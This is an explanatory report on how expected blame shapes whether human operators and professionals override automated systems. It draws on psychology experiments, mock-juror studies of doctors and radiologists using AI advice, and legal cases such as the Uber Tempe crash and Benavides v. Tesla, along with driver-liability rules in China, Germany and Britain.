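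*Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994) reports a survey with 103 respondents, 43 of whom had refused to have their children vaccinated against whooping cough or said they would. Those 43 were more likely than the others to show omission bias, even after the researchers accounted for how dangerous respondents believed the vaccine was. But only about half the people asked replied, and parents who had already refused may have adopted the principle that harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions afterwards, to justify their decision.

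Connolly and Reb challenge this line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, and in the subtitle they ask where the "omission" and the "bias" are. Their question about omission is fair, because a parent who refuses a routine vaccine may have to say no to a doctor, which is more than doing nothing. An operator who leaves the automation in control is a clearer case of omission.

### Letting the clock run out

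In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) varied the threat of punishment. They argue that people choose omissions to avoid condemnation, because others judge omissions less harshly than actions.

People recruited online played a game for real money. One player, the owner, started with a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker did nothing, a computer program took the whole dollar, deducted 15 cents and gave the taker the other 85. Running out of time was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents. In some games, a third player could then deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, at no cost to the third player. A second experiment also let the taker choose an equal split.

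| What the taker did | Nobody could punish | A third player could punish |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Took 10 cents | 8% | 3% |
| Took 90 cents | 64% | 46% |
| Let the time run out | 28% | 51% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Took 10 cents | 6% | 6% |
| Took 50 cents | 32% | 17% |
| Took 90 cents | 41% | 29% |
| Let the time run out | 21% | 49% |

The threat of punishment roughly doubled the proportion of participants who let the time run out. It doesn't seem to have made takers more generous. In the second experiment, the proportion of takers who left the owner at least half the money fell from 38% to 23%, but with only about 70 takers, the fall could be due to chance.

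Takers let time run out mainly because it required no action, rather than for the outcome. In follow-up experiments, they could get 85 cents and leave the owner with nothing only by actively choosing that outcome. About 15% chose it when a third player could punish them, not significantly more than when nobody could. Compared with taking 90 cents, third players punished this active choice more, whereas they had punished running out of time less.

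The size of the punishments makes the takers' motive less clear. In the first experiment, third players deducted an average of 14.4 cents when takers let the time run out and 20.8 cents when they took 90 cents. Takers who let the time run out were therefore left with 70.6 cents on average, slightly more than the 69.2 cents left to those who took the 90 cents. But players guessed that most third players would deduct 21 cents for letting the time run out and 23 cents for taking 90 cents, which would leave takers with 64 cents and 67 cents. By those guesses, letting the time run out would leave a taker with 3 cents less than taking the 90 cents.

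They may have cared about what the third player thought of them as well as about the fine. But the players made their guesses after the game, and the averages include all of them. The takers who did nothing may have expected a bigger difference than the rest.

The owners were less forgiving than the third players and rated the two ways of taking their money as almost equally wrong. An operator therefore has less reason to do nothing when she expects an injured person to complain than when she expects strangers to judge her.

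This is the clearest evidence that expected punishment can make people choose inaction, because the researchers varied the punishment and measured the choice. The game resembles automation a little, since a program does the harm if the player does nothing. But the takers wanted the money. In *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), Baron describes the result as showing how people consider punishment when choosing how to hurt someone else. An operator usually gains nothing from the harm and is deciding whether to prevent it.

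Running out of time also gave takers an excuse, because a third player couldn't be sure they had done it on purpose. An operator has a similar excuse if the failure is sudden or hard to see, but not if an alarm has been sounding for a minute.

### Giving the machine the job

Before anything fails, someone has to decide whether to let the machine do the job. If people are more lenient when a machine makes the mistake, that could be a reason to use one. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, three German researchers tested whether this leniency exists and whether people take advantage of it.

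Their 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would decide if another participant received a payment. For some, the substitute was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected participants said in advance how much they would add to or take from the decision-maker's pay in each case, up to 4 euros. After a bad outcome, the average additions were:

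| Possible substitute | Decision-maker used their own answers | Decision-maker used the substitute's |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| An algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

People gave a small reward even after a bad outcome, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. Decision-makers received about 44 cents more when the algorithm had made the mistake than when they had made it themselves. When a human substitute had made the mistake, the equivalent difference was 10 cents and not statistically significant. But the researchers didn't test whether these two differences differed from each other, and the comparison between machines and people depends on that test.

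More decision-makers delegated to the algorithm (56%) than to a person (46%), as would be expected if they had counted on this leniency, but the difference was not significant. With groups this small, the true rate of delegation to the algorithm could be anywhere from 6 points lower than to a person to 26 points higher. People's estimates of their own mistakes predicted their choices much better, with those who thought they had done badly more likely to delegate. Decision-makers seem to have chosen mainly based on who they thought was more likely to get the puzzle right.

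They may also not have known that people would be lenient, since each made the choice only once and saw nobody else's ratings first. The players in the dollar game underestimated leniency too. They expected third players to deduct 2 cents less for doing nothing than for taking 90 cents, but the actual difference was 6.4 cents. Operators can respond only to the blame they expect, so if people often misjudge how others will react, experiments on how observers assign blame may not predict well what operators do.

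### Having to justify a decision

Many operators know they may have to explain their decisions, though most don't face a fine. This accountability can lead people to avoid deciding. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, asked people to decide about a drug that would help some patients and harm others. People who expected to justify their decision were more inclined to put it off or pass it to someone else. An operator can likewise wait or call a supervisor, which leaves the system in control in the meantime.

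In flight simulators, accountability had a more useful effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people were less likely to accept a computer's recommendations without checking them when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), they checked more because responsibility made them process the information more deeply.

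Both findings can be right. Someone judging a drug can put off the decision and avoid having to defend either answer. In a simulated flight, the plane keeps moving, so failing to respond to a problem is itself a mistake the person may have to explain.

Kupfer and colleagues found no clear effect of responsibility in an office task. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants with the help of a computer dashboard, and then to do the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

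One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems can make errors. The third read that European data-protection law required them to check the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasons.

| Instructions | Pages of fine detail opened, first job | Pages of fine detail opened, second job | Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) |
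|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 14.8 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning about errors led people to open more pages for the first job and do more of some other kinds of checking for the second. The message about responsibility had no statistically significant effect on checking, as measured by clicks, or on the quality of people's choices. Yet the people who received it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6 in the basic group.

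The experiment can't rule out a useful effect, though. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the message's effect ran from about 4 fewer pages to 8 more, and 8 more would have nearly doubled the amount of checking. The task was also easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room to improve.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from the flight simulators. People in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so telling them they are responsible may add little. Earlier research also found that people perform better when they have to answer for how they decide, but not for the result. Another possible reason is that the message didn't favour one choice over the other. A recruiter who expects to explain herself could defend either accepting or overruling the dashboard's ranking. If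 an operator expects equal trouble for a missed intervention and a bad one, accountability may make her more careful without making her more or less likely to take over.

### When doing nothing looks worse

People don't always regard inaction as the safer choice. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) asked people about football coaches whose teams had lost. If the previous match had also gone badly, people expected a coach who kept the same team to feel more regret than one who changed it. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people expect more regret after acting. A coach might feel regret without anyone blaming him, but the same reasoning could apply to blame, because people expect the person in charge to respond once something has gone wrong.

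A person's role can have a similar effect. Ritov and Baron mention earlier research in which people showed the opposite of omission bias when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. This is directly relevant to operators because their job is to step in.

A car plainly heading for a barrier is therefore more like the losing team than the vaccine. The driver can see that something has gone wrong, and she is supposed to correct it. If the car would have crashed anyway, a failed attempt to save it may not harm anyone else. So if expected blame affects her at all, it should make her more likely to take over. People blamed Hank more for intervening than for doing nothing, but he had overridden a car that was driving correctly.

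The comparison with the vaccine fits better earlier in a failure, when the system is behaving oddly and the operator doesn't know whether it will recover. If she takes over, she could hurt someone who would otherwise have been safe, whereas if she waits, she can say afterwards that she had no reason to act. Omission bias and fear of blame would both favour leaving the system in control. At level 3, they may favour this until the car asks the driver to take over, even if a passenger can already see the danger.

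Expected blame might therefore make an operator hesitate at first and then take over once the failure is obvious, as in one version of the delivery robot model. If real operators behave this way, they would take over later but no less often, and a study that only counted takeovers would miss the effect.

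## What happens in jobs where overriding a machine leaves a record?

A radiologist who reads a scan differently from an AI program may leave evidence of the disagreement in the patient's file. If the program was right, the patient's lawyer can show that it flagged the problem and that the radiologist rejected the finding.

In these jobs, overriding a machine means rejecting its recommendation, which differs from taking over a failing car. A doctor usually has time to look again or ask a colleague. She is in no physical danger, so fear for her own safety can't outweigh fear for her career, as it might for a driver. Because the machine only advises, accepting its advice is as much an action as rejecting it, so omission bias gives her little reason to prefer either.

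The first two differences should make the effect of expected blame easier to see. If the effect is small among doctors, it is unlikely to be large for a driver with three seconds to act, but a large effect might not carry over to drivers.

### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects the advice

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual advice from an AI, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who followed or rejected such advice. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and in every version the treatment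 harms the patient.

Each participant read one version and rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, from 1 to 7, with higher ratings meaning more reasonable. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries decide between experts hired by each side. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

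| Who judged | Standard dose, AI had recommended it | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Unusual dose, AI had recommended it | Unusual dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

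(The article gives the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a scale that ends at 7.)

In 2020, a doctor who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than one who gave the same dose against it, whether that dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give an unusual dose therefore scored about half a point lower than one who followed it, because she gained 0.68 points for giving standard care but lost 1.22 for rejecting the advice. Tobia and colleagues consider this difference small, but it runs in the opposite direction to the one the legal scholars had feared.

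The story's outcome may explain some of this. When a doctor rejects the AI's advice and her patient suffers, readers can easily imagine that the AI's dose would have worked. If the patient suffers after she follows the advice, she has at least made the same mistake as an approved system.

About a third of the participants failed comprehension checks or dropped out of the analysis for other reasons. The losses were uneven, leaving 761 people who read about a doctor accepting the advice and 595 who read about one rejecting it. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold if everyone is included, so the uneven losses probably don't explain them.

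Tacconelli and colleagues say their American results replicate the earlier ones. The pattern is the same, but the advantage of following the AI fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. They worded the question slightly differently, so the fall may not mean Americans have become less impressed by medical AI. Still, a doctor who knew only the 2023 figures would have much less reason to fear rejecting the AI's advice.

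German doctors were more lenient overall. Their ratings suggest that the AI's support matters most to a doctor who does something unusual. It added 0.76 points for the unusual dose but only 0.24 for the standard one, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant. The German public gave a doctor almost no extra credit for following the AI's advice to use an unusual dose.

All these ratings are for cases in which the patient has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who wants to avoid liability also has to consider how likely harm is. Suppose that, after harm, a court is twice as likely to hold her liable if she rejected the AI's advice. If rejecting it would cut the patient's risk of harm from 10% to 3%, it would also lower her chance of being held liable. If it would cut the risk only to 7%, rejecting the advice would still be better for the patient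 but would raise her chance of being held liable by 40%.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Scans give a simpler test than drug doses because an abnormality is either present or absent. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, with more than 1,300 participants, which suggested that people blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Bernstein warns radiologists that this could leave them worse off than if they had missed it without AI.

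This resembles a bad intervention. It also fits Avery's bail experiment, in which more of the fault fell on the judge when the adviser was an AI instead of a human, although that judge had followed the advice.

A follow-up experiment changed how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave a drug that breaks up blood clots, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

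In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of participants sided with the patient in the single-reading version, and 53% did in the double-reading version. A Penn State radiologist worked on the research, and the university announced its publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

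The radiologist in the second version missed the bleeding twice and the patient was no better off, yet fewer people found fault. Participants may have seen the first reading as proof of independent judgement, or may have thought that two looks showed more care than one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the double reading changed both the number of looks and the point at which the AI came in. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect its radiologists from lawsuits, whether or not it helped them find more bleeds.

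*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors still have to guess how a court would treat them.

### What doctors say they fear

Those guesses don't all match the mock jurors' ratings. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten American physicians, many of them still in training. They showed each one a picture of an imaginary system that recommended drug doses and asked what mistakes the system and its users might make. They deliberately didn't ask about the law, so the physicians who brought it up did so unprompted.

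One physician worried about having to record accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. In a lawsuit, someone might ask which guidelines the physician had relied on and how well he or she knew them. Another physician found it reassuring to write down that a specialist had been consulted, and a third wasn't sure how a record of the AI's advice would fit into that habit.

Mansi and Riedl conclude that most of the physicians would disregard an AI that disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. If so, fear of blame leads doctors to reject the AI's advice, even though the mock jurors' ratings give them a reason to follow it. The physicians may have misjudged their legal risk. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which doctors changed their practice to avoid legal risks they misunderstood, and in which policy changes had little effect on how much risk they felt.

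But the interviews only weakly support liability as the motive. One physician said she would go back to the sources she had reliably used if she found a discrepancy, and would doubt everything else the AI showed if its reasoning left out a known drug risk. She would have these reasons to distrust the AI even if nobody could sue. All ten interviewees also worried that physicians would rely on the system too much, which is hard to reconcile with a general readiness to ignore it.

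A few people in other interviews expressed the opposite fear. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 professionals were concerned about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. Two thought the system could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians who discussed AI in psychiatry were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. One expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would be at fault if the patient then died by suicide.

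A doctor who expects blame for either following or overriding the machine might order another test or refer the patient to someone else, both familiar forms of defensive medicine. A driver approaching a barrier has no similar option.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers a situation closer to an operator's, in which AI prescribes drugs by itself. It reports a survey of 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe. At most 5% supported letting an AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Support was higher for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for straightforward patients and 14% for complex ones.

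The clinicians then read about prescriptions that had gone wrong and rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. They assigned more responsibility to organisations, such as the health system and the AI company, than to individuals. They rated the clinician as more responsible when the AI had passed the case to one who agreed with its decision. Professionals can therefore be blamed for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing with it, at least by other professionals. These respondents have an interest in who is held responsible, though, since a hospital might blame them.

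None of this shows what doctors do when reading a patient's scan. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 33 said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Yet in an experiment, some radiologists who felt this way often changed their minds because of an AI.

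### Whether the record changes the diagnosis

Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review. Others could delete them once the radiologist has finished. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared keeping and deleting the findings in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, to test whether radiologists agree with an AI more readily when a disagreement would stay on file.

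Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, each at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, the experimenter read out results that the radiologists believed came from different AI programs. The researchers had made up these results, and 12 of the 90 were wrong, with eight healthy patients labeled abnormal and four patients with cancer labeled normal.

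The experimenter told the radiologists before one session that the AI's results would be deleted, and before another that the results would be saved. One radiologist saw through the cover story and hadn't noticed the difference between saving and deleting, so the analysis covers the other five. The table shows how often these five made the wrong decision about the 12 patients.

| | No AI | Wrong AI result, to be deleted | Wrong AI result, to be saved |
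|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient sent for a follow-up scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Patient with cancer not sent for one | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Saving the AI's results seems to have made radiologists slightly more likely to repeat its mistakes. The difference was statistically significant for healthy patients (p = 0.03) but not for those with cancer (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that radiologists feel legally safer agreeing with the AI when its opinion is on record.

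The effect comes from very few decisions. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two decisions. For the patients with cancer, the difference is about one decision out of 20. The effect could easily disappear in a larger study, or turn out to be bigger.

The experiment does help to separate fear of blame from deference to authority. Someone who defers to an AI, or to a senior colleague, thinks that it probably knows better or feels unable to contradict it. Someone who fears blame may be fairly sure that the adviser is wrong and agree anyway. The AI was supposed to be about equally accurate in both sessions, so deference should have been about the same whether or not its results stayed on file. The wrong results raised unnecessary follow-ups by 29 points even when the radiologists expected them to be deleted, and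 saving them added only 5.5 more. Most of the damage therefore came from the advice itself. (The session without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected that comparison.)

Even the 5.5 points may not all be due to fear of blame. A radiologist might take a result more seriously if it is going into the patient's file, because that makes it seem more official. Nobody asked the radiologists why they had agreed with the AI, so their motive is inferred.

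On the other hand, the experiment may understate what happens in a hospital. The radiologists knew they were taking part in research and that no patient could sue them, and a real lawsuit would be a much stronger threat than an experimenter's remark about saving a file. The researchers had also falsely told them that a senior radiologist would compare their performance with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to get the answer right in every session.

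In a final session, the AI's results were again due to be saved, and a box marked the suspicious area on each X-ray that the AI had called abnormal. The radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 33.0% when the results were saved without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on some X-rays and left more attention for the rest. Because this session always came last, the radiologists may also have improved with practice. If the boxes did help, the way an AI shows its results may matter at least as much as whether those results are saved.

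### Polish job centres

An official who follows a computer's decision may be less likely to be sued than a doctor, but she still answers to a manager. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored every entry from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for.

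AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said it should change. This dissatisfaction doesn't show that staff were afraid to override the computer. A clerk who disagreed with a profile might have left it alone because she was busy, doubted she was allowed to change it, or didn't want to explain herself.

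The system did give the clerk some reason to accept its profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, argue that it deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, though according to AlgorithmWatch many complained through administrative law anyway. But if clients can seldom challenge a profile, a clerk may never hear about a wrong one she accepts, while her manager can question her decision to change one. She could then expect trouble only for overriding the machine, even if nobody had ever threatened her.

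Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended giving the unemployed a right to appeal against their profile. This was meant to protect them, but it would also have changed the clerk's incentives, because she might then have had to answer for leaving a wrong profile in place.

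## How do courts and laws divide responsibility?

A crash in which an operator failed to take over, or took over badly, can lead to two kinds of legal case. In a criminal case, the state tries to punish someone, usually the operator. In a civil case, the people harmed seek money and can sue the manufacturer as well as the operator. The operator may therefore be the only person punished, even if a company pays most of the compensation.

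### The Uber test car in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test car in Tempe in March 2018 when it killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in the dark. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found in 2019 that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before braking when it detected an emergency, in case the alarm was false. A warning sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

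Vasquez had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors.

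Uber settled with relatives of the dead woman within weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Because of the settlement and the plea, no jury compared her inattention with Uber's engineering decisions. For example, Talley (2019), in *Automatorts*, cites a report that the car had one lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, while Uber's earlier test vehicles had seven. The reduction narrowed the vertical range the car could detect.

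### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury made that kind of comparison in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the facts both sides agreed on. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator, which raised its speed to 62 mph while the car continued to steer.

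McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and its emergency brakes did not engage. It ran through a T-junction and pushed the Chevrolet into two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job. He said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But he testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Most of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment had made the same mistake, but unlike him, they were looking at the road.

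The car's records gave the jury reason to consider what happened before those 11 seconds. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and using Autopilot again. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

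Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed two claims but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victims' losses, totaled about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

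Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it in punitive damages, although the jury found it half as responsible for the crash as the driver, McGee. He had settled with the victims before the trial, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), so his 67% share of responsibility doesn't reveal what he paid. Another driver could learn from the verdict how one jury divided fault, but little about what she might have to pay herself.

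The split puts more responsibility on the driver than the mock jurors in the experiments put on Hank, who received on average a little over half the total blame for failing to intervene. But Hank had not been speeding or reaching for a phone.

The verdict may still be overturned. Bloom upheld it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M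 Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

 

Business groups have backed Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

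The brief argues that these were not standard in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause crashes by stopping the car for no reason. It also claims that McGee overrode every safety feature. This is Tesla's position, but the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the emergency braking.

Two of the three features would have affected how closely the operator paid attention or whether the operator could rely on the system. If the verdict stands, a manufacturer can be liable for making it too easy for an operator to stop watching, even when the operator is mostly at fault.

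### The Texas crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had engaged Autopilot, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The system was actually Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla feature that is also level 2.

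NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released in July, states that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* describes the complaint against a driver charged with manslaughter, which carries 2 to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that the car had signalled and begun to turn left towards his next delivery when he pressed the accelerator and the car went straight on. He then held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds and never braked. Investigators found no stuck pedal or mechanical fault. They also found searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid", which they cite as evidence that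 he overrode the system deliberately.

If the prosecutors are right, this was a bad intervention, because the system was making a safe turn until the driver interfered. But he told medical staff that he had passed out with his foot on the pedal. If so, he didn't choose to take over. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. The victim's family has sued both him and Tesla. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), their suit alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself. No court has decided between these accounts.

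Both Tesla drivers pressed the accelerator while their cars were steering. A driver who does this to go a little faster may not think of it as a takeover, but the car's data will show an override, and the company can use that to argue that the driver was in control. The Florida jury accepted this argument only in part.

### Who counts as the driver

Some countries have rules about what the person in the driver's seat must do while the car is driving.

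In China, a person who uses driver assistance is still legally the driver. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this on 13 February 2026 in a "guiding case", which lower courts are to consult when they decide similar cases. According to The Straits Times' *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*, a man surnamed Wang had fitted a device that imitated a hand on the steering wheel, set the car to drive itself and fallen asleep, drunk, in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road. A court in Zhejiang province jailed and fined him.

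Wang's conduct was so extreme that her case is a poor guide to how courts would treat an alert driver with two seconds to react. The case establishes that she can't defend herself by saying that the car was driving. A driver can be penalized for failing to watch even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Germany gives drivers of level 3 cars more freedom. Since 2017, its Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver to turn her attention away from the road while the system drives, as long as she stays alert enough to take over. She must do so without undue delay if she receives a takeover request, or if she recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer be used as intended.

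German law defines "without undue delay" as without culpable hesitation, so a driver may take a moment to understand what is happening. But in a civil claim after a crash, the law presumes she is at fault unless she can show otherwise. If it is unclear whether a failure was obvious, the doubt counts against her.

A 2021 law added rules for level 4 vehicles, which have no driver but must have a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can work remotely and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must assess manoeuvres it proposes when stuck and switch the system off when it signals that this is necessary. The main risk for a remote operator is therefore ignoring or misjudging a signal.

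Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the driver's seat. Under the Act, she is the "user-in-charge" if an authorised system is driving and she is in a position to take control. She cannot be convicted of an offence that arises from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or careless driving. She must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for things like insurance.

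Her immunity ends if she takes control. It also ends if the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request, and she has not taken over by the end of the transition period. During that period the car must continue to drive safely, and she remains immune. Afterwards she can be prosecuted as a driver even if she never took control.

British drivers do not have this protection yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The immunity applies only to systems authorised under the scheme, and today's driver assistance would not qualify because it needs constant supervision.

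| | Not taking over, with no request | Ignoring a request | Taking over badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, driver assistance | Costly | Costly | Costly |
| Germany, level 3 | Costly if the failure was obvious | Costly | Costly |
| Britain, authorised systems (not yet in operation) | No driving offence | Costly once the transition period ends | Costly |

The British rule could give an operator a reason to do nothing. In the delivery robot model, M is the penalty for a missed intervention and B is the penalty for harm after a takeover. Before a transition demand, the criminal part of M is zero, while B is the same as for any driver. An operator who notices a problem before the car does and wants only to avoid prosecution should therefore leave the car in control. She would usually have a stronger reason to act, because she is in the car and could be hurt. Germany's duty to respond to obvious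 failures keeps M above zero, but it also exposes operators to arguments about what they should have noticed.

### Acting in an emergency

An operator who takes over and makes a mistake risks less blame if the court makes allowance for how little time they had. In US negligence law, the sudden-emergency doctrine makes this allowance for people who face an unexpected danger they did not create. A jury compares them with a reasonable person who had to act just as fast, and such a person might well choose wrongly.

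The legal standard in an emergency is still reasonable care, though people often say it is lower. The emergency is one of the circumstances that determine what is reasonable, so some states have dropped the separate jury instruction on emergencies.

The idea is older than cars. In *Jones v Boyce*, an English case from 1816, a rein broke on a moving coach and a passenger jumped off because he feared it would overturn. He broke his leg, and the coach stayed upright. He still won damages from the coach's owner, because the broken rein had forced him to choose quickly between two dangers. The driver who mistakes a bend for a drift and swerves is in a similar position, except that someone else is hurt.

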